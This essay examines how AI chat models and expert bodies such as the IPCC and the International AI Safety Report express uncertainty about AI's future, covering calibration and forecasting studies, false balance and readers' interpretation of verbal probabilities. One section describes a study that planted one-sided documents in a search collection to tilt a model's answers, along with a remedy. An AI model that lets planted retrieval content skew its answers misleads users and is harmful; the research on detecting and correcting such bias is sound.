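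Newer models agreed more closely with each other but didn't give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. More expensive models did give higher estimates, though price is only a rough guide to ability. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) to 13.2% at $16.

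Extra reasoning hardly changed the models' best guess, but it widened their ranges, mostly upwards. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end of the range was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning. The stable best guess is consistent with either a remembered figure or a sound estimate, since neither should change much however long a model reasons.

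The models also agreed on the cause. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems in 10%. They almost never chose malicious use.

Kauk doesn't think these are 241 independent judgements. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have drawn on published estimates without mentioning them. He raises the possibility that the more capable models are beginning to base their answers on their own abilities, which would fit their higher estimates, but he says the data don't show this. Developers could test the idea by leaving published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does, five chat models that all answer "about 10%" are probably drawing on much the same sources.

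### Does the prose hide the number?

Kauk required a number every time and never asked for an ordinary conversational reply, so his study can't show whether a model answers "10%" when a user asks for a number but "experts are divided" when the user simply asks whether AI will kill everyone. It would be natural to accuse a model that did this of withholding its estimate.

A direct test would put both versions of several questions to the same models and ask readers what probability the prose conveyed. If a model gave one event 2%, another 10% and another 60%, but described all of them with "experts are divided", the phrase would be a habit unrelated to its estimates. If the prose sounded more or less worried as the estimates changed, it would convey them, though vaguely.

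The accusation also assumes that the model has a settled estimate behind its hedged prose. Models do give up balanced language when a prompt requires a direct answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer yes or no to 160 prompts on ten topics. The share of replies that avoided the choice ranged from 0% to 11% across topics, models and settings, and was usually zero. The exceptions were mostly about abortion and LGBT rights.

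But these yes-or-no answers were easy to influence. In half of the prompts, Adas and colleagues stated a user's opinion and told the model to focus on reasons that supported it, or on reasons that challenged it. If the instruction had no influence, the models would have given the requested answer half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 59% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. Even on whether gravity makes objects fall to Earth, the six models' combined rate was 68%. None of the topics was about AI, but the results are a reason not to treat a model's answer under a strict format as its real opinion.

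In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether models can put a known probability into suitable words. They gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, presented as another program's forecasts of events such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a display of the northern lights. For each set, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and then one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

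GPT-5.4 expressed likelihood well, using phrases for greater likelihood as the probabilities rose. The values that experts attach to those phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of the probabilities. Most of the other models, which were generally much smaller, did far worse. On uncertainty, all nine models used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data. Stating the likelihood and the strength of the evidence outright in the prompt didn't help.

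Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' uncertainty test was harsh in marking models down for leaving phrases unused. Even the most scattered sets of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would never have been apt. They also concede that a forced choice of phrases differs from a normal reply. Still, for a given likelihood, the models' wording hardly changed even though the spread in the data varied about fourfold. This is the best evidence here of a trained manner of speaking, but it concerns only the words for uncertainty, since a model as capable as GPT-5.4 can evidently tell a reader that something is unlikely.

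### How good the numbers are

Users lose little when a model withholds a poor estimate. Researchers can't score a forecast of extinction, but they can score a model's forecasts of events that happen within weeks.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models short news summaries and tested them on 464 Metaculus questions about events after their training data ended. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score on the main set of 334 questions, 0.135, and all but one of the models beat 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Asking the models for a range before their final figure helped slightly.

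Lu concludes that o3 was still far behind the professional forecasters Metaculus hired, who scored 0.0225. But that figure seems to be the experts' median score per question, while o3's is an average over questions. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. They answered only 157 of the questions, so neither comparison is fair, and the size of the gap is unclear.

Most of the models were overconfident, especially about events they called likely. The smaller of two Qwen models was nearly certain of events that happened half the time. Lu then gave the models the same news summaries but asked for a script instead of a forecast. In the script, set on the day the answer became known, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the result. With this prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Their Brier scores on the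 main questions worsened from 0.181 and 0.195 to 0.235 and 0.242, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

The models had the same information in both versions, so the request caused their hedging in the scripts. They may have hedged because they were imitating how people write about careful forecasters. The role of a helpful, even-handed assistant could affect a chat model's answers similarly, although Lu didn't test that.

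*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports a much worse record. Nel gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, a set he calls KalshiBench. All five were overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a forecaster who always gave 40%, the share of questions that came out yes. Nel's prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the model's confidence that the answer was yes. His tables suggest that most models misunderstood the second request.

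| Model | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a chance below 50% only once. It was probably stating its confidence in the answer it chose. A model that correctly answered "no" and wrote "95" to mean it was 95% sure would have received one of the worst possible scores, because the number was read as the chance of "yes". Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with a respectable score and the only one whose numbers nearly always matched its answers.

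Reading the numbers as confidence in the chosen answer makes the models look better but still overconfident. GPT-5.2 averaged 80% confidence and was right 65% of the time, while Claude averaged 74% and was right 69% of the time. When their confidence was above 90%, GPT-5.2 was wrong 28% of the time and Claude 21%.

Overconfidence is therefore the usual fault when models give numbers, which supports some caution. But this evidence is weak for questions about AI's future, because Lu's forecasts resolved after 38 days on average, Nel's questions all closed within a 46-day window, and developers have since released newer models.

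### When users push, and when sources lean

If balance were simply a habit, models might also apply it to settled science. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. He expected users who voiced doubt to push the models into treating the science as one view among several. He generated 135,000 replies to users who were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

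The models didn't retreat into false balance with sceptical users. On climate change, Meta's Llama asserted the consensus nearly three times as often to strongly sceptical users as to neutral ones. Alibaba's Qwen asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral's replies hardly changed. Cheon also trained simple classifiers to detect the user's scepticism from the models' internal activity. The classifiers succeeded every time with Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time with Mistral, so Mistral's replies may have changed little because the user's doubt barely affected its processing.

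Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths did weaken slightly when the user was sceptical. After five rounds of growing scepticism about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. Cheon didn't ask about AI, and larger models may behave differently. But his results suggest that these models give more balanced answers on some subjects than on others. Where nearly all the training data supports one view, their answers do too. The literature on AI risk supports several views, so a more balanced answer there could reflect what the models learned from it.

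The pages a chat model finds when it searches the web can also make its answers balanced or biased. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted accurate but one-sided documents in a collection that a model searched before answering 210 controversial policy questions. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When planted documents made up about 19% of the relevant ones, the average score moved to +0.37 or −0.33, depending on which side the documents took.

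The remedy has two parts. A small program picks two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, as far as the search allows. The prompt then includes an instruction to "weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly" and, if the question is genuinely contested, to reflect that balance. Together they brought the average from +0.37 to +0.02. The instruction alone brought it only to +0.26, so the choice of documents accounted for most of the change. A balanced answer about AI may therefore be an effect of the search.

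This method suits the questions it was built for, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. Yang and colleagues restrict it to issues without a widely accepted answer and count an average of zero as success. If a developer applied it to every question, it would create false balance. For example, hardly any of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said that nobody can build AGI, but a fixed quota would give that view two documents out of five.

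### What developers ask for

Developers publish some of the instructions they give their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. They reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. They also ask for calibrated confidence and balanced perspectives, and treat honesty as a reason to avoid deliberately vague answers. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be objective and to state their uncertainty.

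These documents describe what the companies intend, but Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that a model's behaviour may not match the ideals. So a vague answer from Claude about AI risk would be evidence that Claude had failed to follow the constitution, or that two of the constitution's instructions conflict.

### Where balance and calibration conflict

A model might estimate a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, then write one paragraph on why the danger is real and an equally long one on why it isn't. A reader who takes this as even odds will think a catastrophe is five times as likely as the model estimated.

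Giving both sides equal space can also make a likely event look doubtful. If the evidence made it 95% likely that AI will write more of the world's software in 2030 than it does today, equal paragraphs for and against would suggest a 50% chance. Balance does no harm when the evidence is evenly split or the question is about values.

A model can satisfy both demands by giving the best reasons on each side and then saying which way the evidence leans and how strongly. The chance of extinction is contested among AI researchers, but most of their estimates are on the same side of 50%. If a developer trains a model to treat every contested question as evenly balanced, its answer about extinction will match the views of hardly any of these researchers.

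A bare number is also risky, because users may give it more authority than it deserves. An answer could avoid this by including the number's source. For example, "About half of the AI researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10% chance, and about a quarter gave at least 25%" shows how the researchers' estimates differ and gives the user something to look up.

### The case for reticence

A popular chat model gives similar answers to millions of people. If its estimate about the future of AI is ten times too high or too low, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and fewer people will be left to point out the error. A newspaper columnist who makes the same mistake misleads only that paper's readers, and a rival may correct it.

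In Kauk's comparison, chat models give figures close to 10%, and the newest models agree most closely. The surveyed researchers would probably give very different figures, perhaps 1% from one and 30% from another. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The answer "experts are divided" has an advantage over a bare number because it at least tells the reader that researchers disagree.

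The model's developer also has an interest in the answer. A low estimate might reassure customers and regulators, while a high one might advertise the product's power or help the company argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Askell and colleagues say that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success and that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. A user can't tell from a reply whether either consideration influenced the model's training.

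Commercial and political pressure can affect what a model will answer. In Lu's tests, DeepSeek's models didn't answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, which she attributes to censorship in the company's official service. Kauk found that models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates for extinction than models from American developers. But a joint test of all the regions was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so this is weak evidence that developers' interests affect the estimates.

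A vague answer doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because vagueness can also serve the company. It avoids embarrassing headlines and offends neither customers who fear AI nor those who find that fear absurd. It also reaches as many people as a number would, so it can mislead as many. "Experts are divided" could leave millions of users thinking that half the field expects extinction, or that the experts know nothing.

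These arguments are strongest against a model presenting an estimate as its own judgement. They are much weaker against reporting what surveys found, who answered them and how widely the answers varied, because users can check those claims without trusting the developer. Outsiders can also check the models, since anyone with $35 and Kauk's published code can repeat his test after a new release. A sudden change in one company's figures would be a reason to ask what had changed in its training.

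## How to tell a humble answer from an evasive one

"Experts are divided" can come from a scientist who has weighed the evidence for years, a spokesman who wants to avoid a headline, or a chat model whose training favoured even-handed wording. Listeners can rarely find out which, because they can't see a speaker's motives. They can look closely at the answer, though, and often ask a follow-up. Five questions help:

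1. Could the answer turn out to be wrong?
2. Would it change if the evidence changed?
3. Does it show how much support each position has?
4. Does it apply the same doubt to fast and slow progress, and to good and bad outcomes?
5. Does it identify what is uncertain, and keep facts apart from values?

None of these is reliable alone, since honest answers sometimes fail and evasive ones sometimes pass.

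### What each question catches, and what it misses

"AI could transform research" gives a listener no idea what to expect, because no event could contradict it. But some good forecasts can't be refuted by a single event either. If someone studies a question carefully and arrives at 50%, neither outcome will prove them wrong. A crank's prediction of the date of the apocalypse can be proved wrong, so an answer isn't good just because it is refutable.

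People who have thought about the evidence can usually name something that would change their minds. "Nobody knows" fits a year of breakthroughs as well as a year of failures, so someone who relies on it never has to revise anything. Still, an answer can stay the same for good reasons. A forecaster who expected test scores to double in a year should hardly change her estimate when they do.

Presenting two positions without saying how much weight each deserves can create false balance, which weight-of-evidence reporting is meant to prevent. But some lists aren't forecasts. An aeroplane safety card shows passengers how to get out on land and on water without giving the odds of either, and passengers don't take this to mean that the two are equally likely.

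Speakers can also be vague only about the outcomes they dislike. Someone might call a forecast of catastrophe pure speculation and then predict that AI will cure most cancers. One check is to swap in the opposite outcome and see whether the speaker would still accept the sentence. But a speaker can apply the same standard of evidence to two claims and, without bias, doubt one far more than the other, as a physicist doubts a perpetual-motion machine more than a slightly better battery.

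"It's complicated" could mean that the speaker doesn't know how fast research is moving, what "most" means, or whether automation would be welcome. The listener would need data for the first, a definition for the second and a judgement about priorities for the third. But a speaker can be exact about what is unknown and still be evasive. In the 1960s, a cigarette company could have said truthfully that nobody knew exactly how smoke made a cell cancerous, even though the link between smoking and lung cancer was already well established.

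### A hard case

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on advanced AI for governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that plausible paths for AI to 2030 range from slow "or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration", and that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

On its own this sounds evasive, since it covers almost everything except AI getting worse, but the same section contains a good deal of evidence. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues think it could keep growing until 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They put the total growth at 125-fold in the section's summary and about 3,000-fold in its main text, which correspond to three and five years of growth at that rate.

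They also report reasons AI progress could slow. The next generation of training runs may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, and companies may cut back if revenue doesn't follow. In one test of research engineering, AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones.

The four scenarios behind the range come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail, and Bengio's team adds a historical comparison for each.

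| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
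| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as well as people or better | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Almost nothing that could happen by 2030 would contradict the whole range, but narrower statements can turn out to be wrong, and one already has. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this length was doubling every seven months, which would lead to tasks of several hours in 2027. In May 2026, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at about three hours, roughly a year ahead of that trend.

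The result should make a stall somewhat less likely, since the OECD's stall begins after 2025. It doesn't rule one out, because that scenario allows for tasks lasting hours. But the sentence about plausible paths would have been as defensible in June 2026 as in February, and no scenario had a weight that the new evidence could lower. This is the main weakness of an unweighted range. The team does revise its work in other ways. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they updated the 2025 edition early because a single annual report couldn't keep pace with the field.

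Readers who search the report can find some indication of which scenarios are more likely. Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which counts against a stall. They also cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Faster progress isn't the same as the OECD's fourth scenario, so the comparison is rough. Even so, as of late 2025 the opinions in the report favoured the two middle scenarios, which readers couldn't tell from the sentence about the range.

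The paper is even-handed in its doubt. It examines what could stop progress and what could speed it up, and it warns policymakers against both underestimating AI and overreacting to it. It also lists specific unknowns: when particular abilities will appear, how far data, energy and money will limit progress, and how much AI will speed up its own development. It makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves most of the value judgements to governments.

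### Why the authors might not weight the range

Hobbs and colleagues say they assign no probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress.

A single probability from Bengio's team might also represent hardly anyone in it. The writing group includes Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread over decades, and the senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The text already carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, so officials or journalists might mistake a number for their agreed position. However, the writers had full discretion over the content, so government pressure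 isn't a sufficient explanation.

Scenarios can also be useful without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, groups five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Officials can use them to test whether a policy would still work in each, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). But a ministry that can't prepare equally for all five needs at least a rough idea of which matter most. Scenarios can be combined with probabilities. The appliedAI Institute, for example, asks readers to comment on its probability assessments for a report on AI in Europe.

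Bengio's team could also have published the spread of its members' estimates. That would have shown the disagreement without forcing anyone into a consensus.

### How climate scientists report uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faces similar pressures, and since 2001 it has given its writers rules for describing uncertainty. The 2010 version, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues), has two scales.

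The likelihood scale assigns a probability range to each term. "Virtually certain" means 99% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, "likely" 66% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and describes how well supported a finding is. Writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then judge their confidence from the combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can say so with very high confidence. Someone might also give AI a 50% chance of doing most AI research by 2030, but with low confidence, and answering only "fifty-fifty" would hide that difference.

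Writers can use both scales in one sentence. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report whose writers call it virtually certain that extreme heat will become more frequent and intense as the planet warms, and then add "high confidence".

The guidance also matches the wording to what the writers know:

| What the writers know | What they should provide |
| --- | --- |
| The processes are poorly understood | The state of the evidence and agreement, the governing factors and the key indicators |
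| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible, and how far they expect no opposite change |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, with the basis and assumptions |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, if possible, and what determines its ends |
| A probability | The likelihood, with any assumptions |
| A full distribution | A graph or percentiles, including the extremes |

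Bengio and colleagues could defend their refusal to pick a path under these rules. Low agreement and limited evidence call for the first row of the table, and the team lists the governing factors and several indicators to watch. But under the same guidance, writers should avoid findings so general that they "lose substantive meaning", and a range from plateau to rapid acceleration comes close to that. The team could also have used a lower row for a narrower claim, such as whether AI will handle day-long software tasks by 2030.

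Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid writers from using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, a common evasion. They also require writers to provide a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each key finding. They suggest that group members write down their own estimates before they talk, because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it.

### What readers make of the words

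In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate at the CIA, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

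Official bodies now define "likely" differently. It means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. American intelligence agencies use 55% to 80%.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers understand the American definitions. They gave 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from intelligence reports, such as one that Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. Others could open a table of definitions or hover over the term to see its range, and the last group saw the range in brackets after the word.

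When participants saw only words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 39% with the table, 40% with the hovering note and 66% with the brackets. Fewer than half of the people given the table opened it. Participants also varied more in how they interpreted "unlikely" than "likely", which matters for AI because many of its worst outcomes are in the unlikely range.

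Readers did worse with the IPCC's terms. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from its reports. According to a summary by Wintle and colleagues, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 27% of the time when they had a link to the definitions and 40% when the numbers were in brackets. In a separate study by Budescu's team, the average best estimate was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues suspect that the overlapping definitions add to the confusion, since "likely" officially includes everything that is "very likely".

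Readers' interpretations of two words that the IPCC uses for opposite conclusions differed by only ten percentage points. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers in several studies likewise underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. A writer who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" and means 5% may therefore leave readers thinking the probability is close to 50%. Verbal hedges can create false balance even if the writer has weighted the positions correctly.

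Many experts avoid numbers because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested this with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read about UK unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

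| Average rating | Estimate only | With a numerical range | With a verbal hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across five experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty about a number caused only a small loss of trust, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed as a verbal hedge. In one experiment, the verbal hedge lowered trust in both the number and its writers. A numerical range made the number seem less certain, but its small effects on trust in the number and the writers were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, the verbal hedge again lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the writers.

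AI Impacts concluded in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is reasonable advice for statistics, but AI forecasts are a harder case. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and official statisticians had a method and a record to support it. A range of 30% to 60% for an event in 2030 has neither, and readers might trust it less. Still, the experiments weaken the excuse that vague words are the safe choice, because vague words reduced readers' trust in the writers.

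### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks whether AI will do most AI research by 2030. An evasive answer might be:

> That's a fascinating question, and experts disagree. Some think AI could automate most research within a few years, while others point to serious obstacles. Predictions about AI have often been wrong, so we should keep an open mind.

An overconfident one might be:

> Yes. Anthropic's models did the main part of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At that rate they'll pass half within months. By 2030 human researchers will be unnecessary, and anyone who doubts it hasn't looked at the numbers.

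A weighted one might be:

> I'd say 30% to 60% if "most" means that AI does more than half of the research work at the leading companies while people still choose the goals. If it means no people are involved, I'd say 10% to 30%. The evidence is limited and experts disagree. The share of Anthropic's research tasks led by its models rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that is the company's own figure, and the remaining tasks may be harder. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The median expert on one large panel doesn't expect AI to outdo top professionals in every office job until about 2050, though experts have often underestimated AI's test scores. I'd lower my first estimate to between 15% and 35% if AI's share at the leading companies is still below half at the end of 2027, and raise it to about 85% if it is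 above half.

| Question | Evasive | Overconfident | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could it turn out wrong? | No | Yes, clearly | Partly, and some of it by the end of 2027 |
| Would it change with the evidence? | Names nothing that would change it | Dismisses doubters in advance | Yes, by stated amounts |
| Does it show support? | Only "some" and "others" | Cites one company's figures | Names people on both sides and gives their forecasts |
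| Is the doubt even? | Yes | Doubts only the sceptics | Questions both the company's figure and the cautious experts |
| Does it identify what is uncertain and separate values? | No | No | Defines "most", names the weak evidence and leaves values aside |

A listener who checked only for even-handed doubt would think the evasive answer fair, because it expresses equal doubt about everything. The overconfident answer does best when the test is whether an answer could turn out to be wrong, and it rests on a real trend that the evasive answer leaves out.

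The weighted answer is weakest on whether it could be wrong. Its main range lies mostly inside the IPCC's "about as likely as not", so no outcome in 2030 would refute it, and without the reasons it would look much like a shrug. But its figures for the end of 2027 commit the speaker to more than they seem to. Taking the middle of each range, the estimate is 45% now, 25% if AI's share stays below half and 85% if it passes half. If $s$ is the chance that it passes half by then,

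$$0.85s + 0.25(1-s) = 0.45,$$

which gives $s = 1/3$. The speaker has therefore made a forecast that others can score in little more than a year, assuming that the companies publish comparable figures.

The tests assess an answer by what people could know when the speaker gave it, so its later reputation may differ. If AI does most AI research by 2030, the overconfident speaker, who gave a probability of 100%, gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the weighted speaker, who gave 45%, gets about 0.30. If it doesn't, their scores are 1 and about 0.20. The evasive speaker gets no score either way.

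Few interviews leave room for an answer as long as the weighted one, but a speaker can say "somewhere between 30% and 60%, on limited evidence" in a few seconds. The interviewer can then ask for the reasons.
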